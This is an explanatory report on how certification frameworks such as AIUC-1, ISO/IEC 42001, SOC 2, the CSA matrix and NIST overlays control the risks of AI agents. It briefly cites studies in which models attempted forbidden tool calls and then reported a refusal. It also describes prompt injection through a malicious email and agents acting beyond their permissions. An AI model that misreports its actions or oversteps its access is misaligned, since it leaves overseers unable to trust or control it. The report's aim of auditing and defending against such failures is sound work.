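# How Risk and Control Frameworks for Certifying AI Agents Are Built

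## What a risk and control framework does

A risk and control framework lists the harms a system could cause, the measures that address them, and the evidence an outside examiner needs to see for those measures. Auditors use such frameworks to judge whether a company has earned a certificate. Frameworks have only recently begun to cover AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to pursue a given goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often through tools such as a payment service or a customer database. A venture-backed start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched one framework for agents, AIUC-1, in 2025, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by the security executive Lenny Zeltser.

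### From a risk to a decision

In July 2026 AIUC wrote to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, about how banks should adopt AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes the steps from each risk to a decision about whether to run the agent. These steps are easier to follow with a hypothetical example, a support agent that serves many business customers from one database.

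The risk is that the agent shows one customer's records to another. A requirement states the outcome the company must reach to address that risk, such as AIUC-1's A005, "Prevent cross-customer data exposure". A control is a specific measure that helps reach the outcome, such as encrypting each customer's data with a separate key. Evidence shows an auditor that the control exists and works. It can be a configuration file, an access log, or the record of a test in which someone posing as one customer tried to extract another's data. Before running the test, the assessor sets an acceptance criterion, which is the result that will count as a pass. The assessor then compares the actual result with the criterion to reach a finding. If the finding is bad, the company has to repair the control and test again.

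Some risk remains after the repairs, and AIUC leaves the institution that runs the agent to decide whether to accept it. The assessor only supplies findings, and the institution may approve the agent, approve it with conditions, restrict it, suspend it or retire it.

The middle of the chain exists because controls can fail. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, with a note that controls may not always have the intended effect. The ends of the chain are weak points too. An auditor who checks every listed control will still miss a harm that nobody listed, and a test with no pass mark fixed in advance produces a result that the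 company can interpret however it likes.

Frameworks use the word "control" for items at different levels. In AIUC-1, a requirement is an outcome, and a control is a measure that helps to reach it. For example, D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", is a requirement, and D003.1, the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls, is a control under it. Zeltser says AIUC-1 has "50+ controls", but that count fits its requirements (51 in force in the July 2026 release), and it has many more controls. In ISO/IEC 42001, defining and allocating responsibilities is a control, while the nearest item in AIUC-1, E004 on accountability for system changes, is a requirement. A buyer who compares two products by the number of controls each has passed may therefore be comparing different kinds of items. AIUC-1's distinction between requirements and controls is the safer one to use across frameworks.

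### Design and operation

A control can be well designed and still fail in use. Suppose a company requires a human to approve every deletion its agent proposes. To assess the control's design, an auditor asks whether the rule would stop a wrongful deletion if people followed it, and can judge this from a policy and a settings page. To assess its operating effectiveness, the auditor needs records over a period, such as the past six months, that show whether people followed the rule or approved everything in batches without looking.

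Accountants built this distinction into SOC 2, a report in which a certified public accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. The accountant measures the company's own controls against the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a single date. A Type II report covers their operation over at least three months and typically six to twelve, according to the *SOC 2* page of the software-architecture project arc42. The accountant also describes the tests and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so customers can see these as well as the opinion.

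Long observation periods suit a payroll service better than an agent, because the model underlying an agent can change during the period. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major releases of the most capable models at roughly 110 days. A year of an agent's records may therefore cover three different models, and an auditor who pools those records averages over what are arguably three different products.

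### What an agent changes for an auditor

An auditor can check a chatbot by reading what it wrote, but an agent's text may be the least important part of the record. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's message, such as "I have booked the flight", from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. To find out whether the booking exists, the auditor has to look in the reservation system.

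An agent also logs in to other systems with credentials, and the damage it can do depends on what those credentials allow. It may work unobserved for a long time. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, describes hundreds of decision cycles before a human sees any output. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but many of an agent's actions are hard to reverse.

AIUC distinguishes the agent from the agentic system, which is the whole deployed arrangement around one or more agents: models, prompts, data, memory, tools, permissions, human oversight and environment. The institution approves that system for an operating envelope, meaning the tasks, users, tools, limits and approval rules within which the agent may run. A material change is one large enough to put the earlier assessment in doubt. AIUC lists possible material changes, including a new model version, a reworded prompt,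 an extra tool, a higher transaction limit and a new type of attack. It prefers reassessing only the affected parts, provided the company can show that the change did not affect the rest.

An experiment supports including a reworded prompt on that list alongside a new model. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and tested them with requests for forbidden actions. They varied the end of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version had no addition, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools freely. Across these versions, the share of runs with no forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. A certificate that specified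 the model but not the prompt would not have captured this variation.

### An organisation, a model or a deployed system

An assessor can examine the organisation that builds or runs AI, the underlying model, or the deployed agentic system. Vendors often present a result for one of these as if it also applied to the others.

ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) page describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of managing AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Under the standard, a company sets an AI policy, assesses its risks, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A company could do all this well and still give one agent far more database access than its task needs. Likewise, one carefully built agent is weak evidence of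 how the company will handle the next.

Tests of a model measure its abilities and its readiness to refuse harmful requests. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) checked whether models still refuse harmful requests when they have tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets that made the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus the kind of pressure attackers use. They used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as those that left an authorisation field empty. Across the five openly available models they tested, between 10 and 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools under ordinary prompting.

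Command R 7B's 10 percent rate is low because the model mostly failed to act, not because it acted safely. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The wording of the system prompt also affected the rates. A safety reminder cut the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 25 percent to 3 percent.

These percentages come from five models tested in a bare set-up with no memory or planning, and they should not be applied to commercial agents. Cartagena and Teixeira also found this gap. In all six of their models, there were runs where the model refused the request in its final message although it had already attempted the forbidden call. This happened in 219 runs under the prompt that stressed safety. An auditor reading only the messages would have marked all such runs as passes.

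Part of the reason is that a model runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it context, carries out its tool calls and determines when it stops. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. A harness therefore can't be given one rating that holds for every agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five settings of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, running each configuration five times. In 42 percent of configurations, some runs finished and others did not. The information given to the agent affected results more than the size of its model did. Both papers measured success at tasks rather than safety, so their results bear on certification indirectly. They are still evidence against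 attributing a score to the model alone or establishing it from a single run.

AIUC concludes that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured deployment is properly controlled. AIUC has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it certifies deployments, but the experiments support it, as do writers with other concerns. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) treats trustworthiness as a matter of deployment and proposes assessing the model together with its prompts, tools, guardrails and oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of the companies that develop the most capable models and calls for deployment-level assessments alongside them. It also argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has been audited too. A flaw in the model can surface in every product that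 uses it, and the company building the product may have no way to anticipate it.

How long a result stays valid also depends on what was assessed. Gomez and colleagues compare audits inside AI developers and judge that model-level assurance goes out of date fastest, because attack methods and model designs keep changing. They judge that assurance about logging, access control and monitoring lasts longer, and assurance about governance lasts longest. These ratings are not based on measurements, but they suggest a trade-off between how long evidence lasts and how directly it concerns what the AI does.

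### Assurance, certification and accreditation

Assurance is an independent, evidence-based judgement on whether the controls for a defined system are well designed and working. Certification is a formal statement that something conforms to specified criteria. If a standard omits an agent's worst risk, the agent can meet every criterion and be accurately certified, but its owner will still lack assurance about that risk.

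ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, classifies such statements by who makes them. *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines a company's statement about its own product as a declaration. Certification must come from a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A customer who inspects a supplier is a second party. ISO adds that a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, and that the body that issued it may suspend or withdraw it if the product no longer meets the requirements.

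Accreditation is recognition by a higher body that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but does not certify companies against them. Certification bodies examine companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies examine the certifiers. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one. The Global Accreditation Cooperation became the umbrella organisation for accreditation bodies when the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) closed in January 2026. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) page is still available as an archive.

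AIUC-1 has fewer levels of oversight. AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. ISO's vocabulary allows an accreditation body to get its authority from a scheme's owner, so AIUC can legitimately call its auditors "accredited". But Zeltser points out that this accreditation rests on AIUC's own authority, not that of an external accreditation body, and he sees conflicts of interest in the arrangement.

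Two well-known frameworks do not lead to a certificate. SOC 2 results in an accountant's opinion, which AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page classifies as an assurance report, so a vendor that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is using the term loosely. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on finding and managing AI risks and offers no direct route to certification. In ISO's terms, a company that announces it follows the NIST framework is making at most a declaration.

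## How AIUC-1 arranges risks, requirements and controls

AIUC launched in San Francisco in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding to offer standards, audits and insurance for AI agents, according to TechIntelPro's *AIUC Launches with $15M to Build AI Confidence Infrastructure* (2025). KPMG, an accounting firm that has a certificate for one of its own AI capabilities, says AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. In October 2026 AIUC and AICPA launched an assurance that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

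AIUC certifies identified agentic systems rather than the companies that run them, though announcements tend to make this unclear. In *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported BlackLine's statement that it is the first agentic financial operations platform to earn the certificate. A buyer would still need to find out which agents and versions the auditors examined. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit for certification. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, but the requirements and controls attached to that submission don't include one.

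*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares the main AI standards and puts AIUC-1 at the prescriptive end. It also describes AIUC-1's scope as narrow, since the standard applies to systems built on large language models, especially agents, and has no controls for the upstream cloud and model providers.

### The six risk areas

The attachment reproduces the July 15, 2026 release of AIUC-1, which has 51 active requirements in six risk areas. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), so the counts below are for that release.

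Data and privacy (A) has eight requirements. Two require the company to give customers policies on how it uses their inputs and who owns the outputs (A001, A002). A003 limits the data an agent can access. The other five address what an agent might disclose or produce: trade secrets, one customer's data shown to another, personal data, material that infringes someone's copyright or trademark, and passwords or other credentials (A004 to A008).

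Most of the ten security requirements (B) concern outside attackers. The company has a third party run adversarial tests (B001), watches for hostile inputs (B002) and filters them (B005). Hostile inputs include prompt injection, which is text written to override an agent's instructions. The company also limits what it publishes about its technology (B003), hinders automated probing of its system (B004) and restricts how much each output reveals (B009). B007 covers user access, and B008 covers hosting. B006 restricts the agent's own actions, and B010 promotes secure programming patterns for agents that write code.

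Safety (C) has twelve requirements, mostly about what an agent produces. The company lists its risks (C001) and tests the system before deployment (C002). It then adds safeguards against harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, high-risk outputs specific to that agent, and outputs that carry security flaws such as unsafe links (C003 to C006). C007 to C009 cover flagging, monitoring and intervention by users. Outside testers examine three kinds of output at least every three months (C010 to C012).

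Reliability (D) has only four requirements, for two problems. D001 and D002 address hallucination, and D003 and D004 address unsafe tool calls.

Accountability (E) has fifteen requirements. Three call for failure plans (E001 to E003). The rest cover approving changes, data storage, vendors, internal reviews, third-party access, acceptable use, processing locations, legal compliance, quality management, activity logs, disclosure that users are dealing with an AI, and documents about how the system works. Society (F) has two requirements, which address misuse for cyber attacks (F001) and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm (F002).

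LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January 2026 version, states the harm at stake in each area. For reliability, this is misinformation, financial loss and legal liability from invented outputs and unauthorised tool calls. The July text has no such statements and marks the areas only by the letters in the requirement codes. Under C001, the company itself describes most of the harms.

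### Numbers, shoulds and mays

In a code such as D003.1, the letter identifies the risk area, the three digits identify the requirement, and the digit after the point identifies the control. AIUC doesn't reuse the numbers of retired requirements. It has retired E007 and E014, so area E has fifteen requirements but its numbers run to E017. For the same reason, Aguardic counted 51 requirements in March 2026 when only 49 were active. AIUC then added A008 and B010, which brought the number of active requirements to 51 in the July release.

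Under each requirement, the July text lists "shoulds" and "mays". Under A006, on personal data, a company should put safeguards in place against leaks through outputs and logs, for example by removing personal identifiers automatically. It may also connect the agent to its existing software for preventing data loss. Counting the entries under active requirements gives this distribution:

| Risk area | Active requirements | Shoulds | Mays |
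|---|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| B. Security | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| C. Safety | 12 | 29 | 12 |
| D. Reliability | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| E. Accountability | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| F. Society | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 118 | 66 |

AIUC also divides controls into mandatory ones, which a company must meet if the requirement applies, and supplemental ones, which it can choose to meet. These labels appear in AIUC's online registry but not in the July text. However, AIUC calls three controls supplemental elsewhere in its submission (C005.2, C007.3 and D003.4), and all three match "may" statements. This suggests that "should" statements are generally mandatory and "may" statements are supplemental.

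The reported total of 130 controls, half of them mandatory, is harder to check, because the 184 entries don't correspond one to one with numbered controls. C002 has three "should" entries: test the system, assess the problems found, and get approval from a named person. AIUC's submission cites a single control, C002.1, for testing and approval together. E001 has four "should" entries, and the submission cites one plan, E001.1. The total is arithmetically plausible. If each "may" entry were one supplemental control, there would be 66 of them, about half of 130, and AIUC would have had to merge the 118 "should" entries into about 64 mandatory controls. The July text alone doesn't show whether it did.

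Whole requirements can be optional too. AIUC's submission lists C007, C008, C009, E013 and E017 as optional, and there may be others. In March, Aguardic described the security requirements as a mix of mandatory and optional, and all the requirements for data and privacy, reliability, and society as mandatory.

The two levels of choice combine oddly in C007, "Flag high risk outputs for human review", which is an optional requirement. A company that adopts it should define high-risk outputs and detect them automatically, but it only "may" set up a workflow for a person to review them. A company could therefore satisfy C007 without a working process for human review.

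Some of what AIUC recommends to financial regulators is optional in its own standard. It proposed to the Financial Stability Board that every agent have a unique identity, that staff be able to pause an agent and test that the pause works, and that records allow investigators to reconstruct what happened. In AIUC-1, a unique identity for each agent is optional (a "may") under A003. C009, which covers ways for users to pause or stop a system, is also optional, although the failure plans mention the ability to freeze a system as an example. Under E015, basic activity logs are a "should", but a record of the full chain of an agent's tool calls, delegations and approvals is a "may".

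A reasonable explanation for the difference is that AIUC was advising on banks, often on their high-risk uses, while the standard also has to fit a small company's support bot. A bank that buys a certified agent should still ask which optional items the vendor adopted.

### One harm from prevention to response

Hallucination is the clearest example of a harm that AIUC-1 addresses with several requirements. A hallucination is a false or unsupported output stated as fact. For example, an airline's AI support agent might tell a passenger that a nonrefundable fare is refundable.

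D001 covers prevention. The company should have a way to check facts and flag uncertain answers, and should validate sources, for example by requiring citations. AIUC's submission describes the first of these controls, D001.1, as groundedness safeguards, which check whether an answer follows from the documents the agent was given. Here the safeguard would compare the answer with the fare rules and hold it back. Under D001, the company may also display a confidence level to the passenger.

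Under D002, outside experts test the agent for hallucinations at least every three months. The company should keep records of the experts' qualifications and independence, and track repairs until they are complete.

E003 is the failure plan, which names the people responsible and sets out how they will tell customers, correct the agent or freeze it. But it applies to hallucinations that cause "substantial customer financial loss", and AIUC gives no figure for that. One passenger's fare might not qualify. Defining types of hallucination incident is optional, so a company can have a plan without agreeing on when to use it.

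Detection is the weakest step. D001 may catch a doubtful answer before it reaches the customer, but neither reliability requirement on hallucination includes checking answers that customers have already received. That monitoring, such as regularly sampling outputs for review, comes under C008, which is optional. A company that leaves out C008 might learn about the false refund promise from an angry passenger or the next quarterly test, and by then the agent could have repeated it many times.

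### Harms with part of the pattern missing

Prevention, detection, third-party testing and a failure plan recur for other harms, though AIUC doesn't present them as a template. Setting them side by side makes the gaps easier to see.

| Harm | Prevention | Detection | Third-party test | Failure plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | D001 | C008 (optional) | D002 | E003 |
| Harmful output | C003 | C007, C008 (both optional) | C010 | E002 |
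| Hostile input | B005 | B002 | B001 | E001 |
| Out-of-scope output | C004 | C004 | C011 | None of its own |
| Unsafe tool call | D003 | D003 | D004 | None of its own |
| One customer's data shown to another | A005 | None of its own | None of its own | E001 |
| Insecure generated code | B010 | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |
| Catastrophic misuse | F002 | F002 (a may) | Model developer's results only | None of its own |

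Hostile input has the fullest set of controls. This is the area closest to conventional cybersecurity, where companies have long combined filters, alerts, penetration tests and breach plans.

AIUC-1 has no failure plan for wrong actions, which is the gap that matters most for agents. Its three plans cover privacy and security breaches (E001), harmful outputs (E002) and costly hallucinations (E003). Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and cancels 300 valid orders. There has been no breach, and the agent has made no false statement. A company could stretch "harmful outputs" to include the cancellations, but AIUC's examples under E002 are discriminatory content, offensive material and inappropriate recommendations, all things an agent might write. Dealing with a wrong action calls for different work, such as finding every affected record, reversing what can be reversed and compensating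 people for the rest. The definition of an AI incident that AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board includes unauthorised actions and operational disruption, so it covers more than the three plans do.

None of AIUC-1's eight data and privacy requirements calls for a third-party test. The six requirements that do are in security (B001), safety (C010 to C012) and reliability (D002 and D004). Testers may still find that one customer's data leaks to another, since D004 includes tool calls that reach restricted information. But a company could complete every test without anyone having tried to extract another customer's records.

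Blanks matter where the requirement is to prevent something, because prevention can fail without anyone noticing. They are acceptable for some other requirements, such as a policy on data ownership, which needs no failure plan, or a list of processing locations, which needs no attack test.

### Tool calls and unauthorised actions

D003, under reliability, covers tool calls that execute unauthorised actions, access restricted information or make decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. B006, under security, covers agent actions beyond the intended scope and authorised privileges. The two outcomes are nearly identical, but the controls differ.

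Under B006, a company should limit which services an agent can connect to and raise an alert when the agent tries to reach others. Under D003, it should check each tool call before it runs, cap the number and value of transactions, and log the calls. An agent with access to money needs both. For example, B006 keeps a refund agent out of the payroll system, while D003 stops it from using its permitted refund tool to pay $5,000 on a $50 order.

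AIUC may have meant security to cover attackers and reliability to cover the agent's own mistakes. That distinction is hard to apply to agents. If a refund agent reads a malicious email and pays the sender, an attacker caused the failure, but the failure itself is an unsafe tool call. AIUC cited only D003 and D004 when it worked through an unauthorised refund for the Financial Stability Board, but it also cited B006 when it matched AIUC-1 to the Board's practice on cyber risk.

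Both requirements include restricting the agent to approved MCP servers, which are programs that give agents access to tools through a shared protocol. One configuration file could serve as evidence for both, and the report would then show two passes that depend on the same list. If that list is wrong, both safeguards fail, so an auditor shouldn't count them as independent layers of defence.

Findings can also end up where the reader doesn't look. A bank's security team that asks a vendor for only the security results would miss D004, the one requirement for recurring outside tests of tool calls. An assessor can avoid both problems by following one forbidden action through the whole system. For the $5,000 refund, the assessor would check whether the agent could see the account (A003), whether it could reach the payment service (B006), whether anything checked the amount (D003), and whether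 the log shows the attempt (E015).

### Fifteen requirements for accountability, two for society

The number of requirements in an area is a poor measure of how important AIUC considers it. Accountability has many requirements partly because it covers many separate duties, each with its own document. Aguardic, which sells compliance automation software, judged that software could enforce only three of the active accountability requirements: acceptable use, activity logging and AI disclosure. It classed the rest as work for people, such as writing plans and holding reviews.

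The number of requirements in each category doesn't act as a weight in the certificate, since a company has to meet every mandatory requirement that applies to it. But a percentage score can mislead a buyer, because an agent that failed both society requirements and met all the rest would score 96 percent.

The Society section is short because most companies that deploy an agent build on someone else's model and have little influence over whether that model can explain how to make a pathogen. The only "should" under F001 and F002 is to have test results from the model's developer, covering cyber abilities for F001 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities for F002. Monitoring one's own agent for signs of such misuse is a "may".

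This partly supports Zeltser's criticism that documents alone can satisfy some controls in safety and society. The criticism is clearly right about society, where AIUC says that companies "implement or document" guardrails. It applies less to safety, where the company also has to put safeguards in place and bring in outside testers. Relying on the developer's results is also a problem because the developer tested the model, which may behave differently once it has tools, as Gupta and colleagues found. A deployer could therefore meet F001 with results that don't hold for its own agent.

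### The risk list that each company writes

C001 affects more of the standard than any other requirement. It requires a company to write a risk taxonomy, which lists the kinds of harm its system could cause and grades the severity of each. The January wording in LatticeFlow's catalogue named harmful, out-of-scope and hallucinated outputs and the risks of tool calls. The July wording is more general. It requires a taxonomy "based on system capabilities and deployment context", and the examples of harm now appear in the "should" provisions.

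Ten other requirements use this list or its categories. The list determines what the company tests before deployment (C002), which agent-specific outputs it blocks (C005), and what it flags (C007) and monitors (C008). It also shapes the scope of five of the six third-party tests (C010, C011, C012, D002 and D004), and a company may use it to define the harmful outputs in its failure plan (E002). The sixth test, B001, depends on a separate list of adversarial risks, which the company also draws up.

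An omission in the taxonomy therefore carries over into the tests and controls based on it. Suppose a company with an AI travel-booking agent never lists "buys a non-refundable ticket without asking" as a risk. It has no reason to test for that behavior before launch or to block it, and outside testers working from the same list may not try it either. The company could then pass several requirements without anyone checking for this risk, and the agreement between internal and third-party tests would look like confirmation.

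AIUC has good reason to leave the risk taxonomy to the company, because a coding assistant and an agent that talks to patients can do very different damage. A universal list would be too vague or too long. The standard still limits what the company can leave out. C010 names six kinds of harmful output, including high-risk advice, bias and deception, and D004 names the three kinds of unsafe tool call. The company should also align its taxonomy with external frameworks and update it, for example after incidents.

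This protection is weakest for harms particular to one agent, which are the reason for having a company-written list. C012, "Third-party testing for customer-defined risk", covers these harms. Its title could mislead a buyer, because the "customer" is in effect the company seeking the certificate. The airline or bank that buys the agent doesn't define these risks unless it has negotiated a say. The seller also sets the severity grades, including the thresholds for flagging an output, according to its own tolerance for risk. Two certified agents that do the same job may have faced different tests and thresholds, so a buyer can't compare them without seeing both taxonomies.

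An auditor should therefore assess C001 before the requirements that depend on it. The auditor should check the taxonomy against something other than the company's own account of its risks, starting with the agent's permissions. If the agent can issue refunds, delete files and send email, the taxonomy should have an entry for the misuse of each. Passing a test for C012 means little if an important tool has no entry.

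C002 also depends on E004, because pre-deployment testing applies to changes that need formal review or approval, and the company defines those changes under E004. AIUC lists a new model, material edits to the system prompt, added or removed guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10 percent shift in evaluation results. The list omits new tools and wider permissions, although AIUC includes both in the list of material changes it gave the Financial Stability Board. A company that copied the E004 list word for word could give its agent a payment tool and, if it saw no change to the user's workflow or the evaluation results, deploy the tool without the C002 tests.

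## How other frameworks are arranged and matched to one another

AIUC-1 groups its requirements by the kind of harm they address. Other frameworks group theirs by who is responsible, by type of security measure, by management process or by type of threat. The grouping affects where an auditor looks for a given risk and who has to deal with it.

The earlier example of a refund agent that pays $5,000 on a $50 order makes the designs easier to compare. Suppose a software vendor built the agent on another company's model and sold it to a retailer. In AIUC-1, the overpayment falls under D003, the requirement on unsafe tool calls, which the certificate holder, normally the vendor, has to meet.

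### Domains and roles in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud services, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Version 1.0, from July 2025, had 243 controls in 18 domains, such as identity management, logging and model security. An AICM control is closer to what AIUC-1 calls a requirement.

The matrix also divides the work among five roles. A cloud provider supplies the computing, a model provider supplies the model, and an orchestrated service provider supplies the layer that connects models to data and tools. An application provider builds the product, and an AI customer uses it. The same control can therefore require different work from the vendor and the retailer.

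The closest match for the refund is AIS-11, in the application and interface security domain. Its whole text is "Establish security boundaries for agents", which gives an auditor little to test. The guidelines for each role contain the detail. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), an auditor checks that the retailer has a policy on using agents and trains employees before they use them. The retailer should also approve agent-enabled tools based on a risk assessment, monitor their use for inappropriate actions, and require vendors to document what their agents can do and what controls they have.

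A retailer could pass all of these checks even if its refund tool had no upper limit, because none of them has the auditor inspect the tool's configuration or attempt an excessive refund. AIS-10, on validating outputs, comes closer because it has the customer run regular red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The exercises include "excessive agency", a security term for an AI that has more permissions or autonomy than its task needs. An auditor who relied on the title of AIS-10 might examine only the agent's text and not its refunds.

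Roles can be hard to assign. If the retailer wrote the agent's prompts and connected the agent to its own payment system, it did part of the application provider's job. The guidelines allow for this under AIS-04, on secure development, where the auditor starts by asking whether the customer builds AI applications or only calls someone else's, and who manages the configuration and prompts.

The matrix also limits how far a buyer can rely on a vendor's certificate. A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and the auditor confirms that the customer doesn't depend solely on its providers' audits. The assessment should cover the customer's own settings. If the retailer buys a certified agent and then raises its refund limit, the vendor's auditor won't have seen the new limit.

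The Cloud Security Alliance also runs STAR, a programme with a public registry where companies list their security assessments. The Alliance says vendors can add an AIUC-1 certificate to their listing. This makes the certificate easier to find, but the assessment behind it is still AIUC's. The Alliance has been drafting a separate STAR scheme for agents.

### NIST's overlays for a security catalogue

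NIST starts with SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use for their information systems. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, such as access control, incident response and risk assessment. It then draws up baselines from the catalogue, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would cause low, moderate or high damage.

An overlay adapts these controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and guidance made by tailoring a baseline. Tailoring can mean changing a control's wording, recommending values for its blanks (such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities), or explaining how it applies.

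NIST (2026) shows how this would work in an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers uses such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST first matches known attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53. It then notes which controls an organisation should already have, assuming the organisation has adopted the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to the use case.

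The outline's summary table lists eleven sample controls. NIST planned to tailor the explanatory discussion of all eleven and recommend a value for one, on vulnerability scanning, but marked none for a change to the requirement itself. Under the new discussion for AC-06, "Least Privilege", the organisation identifies the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. On this evidence, the overlays will mostly explain how to apply existing security controls to AI, though NIST also invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

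NIST plans to cover single-agent and multi-agent systems in the fifth and last volume of the series, IR 8605D. It aimed to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it had the resources, and to release public drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). As of October 20, 2026, the newest draft on its project page was still the January outline, and there was no draft of the volume on agents.

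The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026. An executive order of September 29 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so NIST's project page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). Documents that NIST had already issued keep their old titles, and a crosswalk may cite either name for the same work.

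The existing catalogue covers part of the refund problem. AC-06, on least privilege, requires the organisation running the system to limit access for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users", which is a fair description of an agent. But least privilege mainly determines whether the agent should have the refund tool at all. A cap on each refund fits better under AC-03, on enforcing access rules, or SI-10, on checking inputs. Both AC-03 and SI-10 are candidates for the predictive AI overlay.

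Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1, argues that established AI governance frameworks predate the widespread use of agents, while AIUC-1 was written for them. The dates are correct, but the argument is weaker against SP 800-53, because NIST had long dealt with software that acts for people. Auditors still lack guidance on questions specific to agents, such as whether an agent should inherit all the permissions of the employee it works for.

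The overlays may also leave out some harmful mistakes. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and NIST builds them from a list of attacks. A malicious email that tricks the agent into paying $5,000 is an attack NIST can start from, but no attack is involved if the agent misreads the order. Least privilege would limit the damage in both cases, but an overlay built from attacks gives an organisation less reason to test for honest errors.

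NIST has a second project on agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. Later frameworks could draw on its work, but it isn't a set of controls and doesn't lead to a certificate.

### Management clauses and an annex in ISO/IEC 42001

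ISO/IEC 42001 is organised around how a company manages AI. Clauses 4 to 10 set requirements for the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover areas such as policies, AI impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, and relations with suppliers and customers. The company selects from these controls in its statement of applicability.

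No control in Annex A specifically covers tool calls. The company would first identify the risk of an excessive refund in its own risk assessment under clause 6, if someone thought of it. Several controls would then apply. Under A.9.4, the company ensures that it uses the system as intended. A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring, and A.6.2.8 covers event logs. Under A.10.2, the company allocates responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers. The retailer and the vendor could each hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still disagree about who should have set the refund limit, unless they had applied A.10.2 to that question.

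The open design lets a company add tool overreach to its risk assessment without waiting for ISO to revise the standard. But as with AIUC-1's C001, any risk the company omits from its own list is also missed in later work. This is a bigger problem under ISO/IEC 42001 because it has no equivalent of D004, which requires outside tests of tool calls whether or not the company considers them a serious risk.

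Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says companies with ISO 42001 certification have a head start on AIUC-1, particularly in governance and data security. Sensiba benefits if clients pursue both certifications, but the claim is plausible for AIUC-1's accountability requirements, many of which call for policies, assigned roles and reviews. It is much less plausible for the reliability requirements, because a management system does not produce evidence of an agent's behavior, such as a record of it refusing a $5,000 refund.

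### Singapore's framework and the OWASP list

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance in four parts: an organisation should assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and enable end users to act responsibly.

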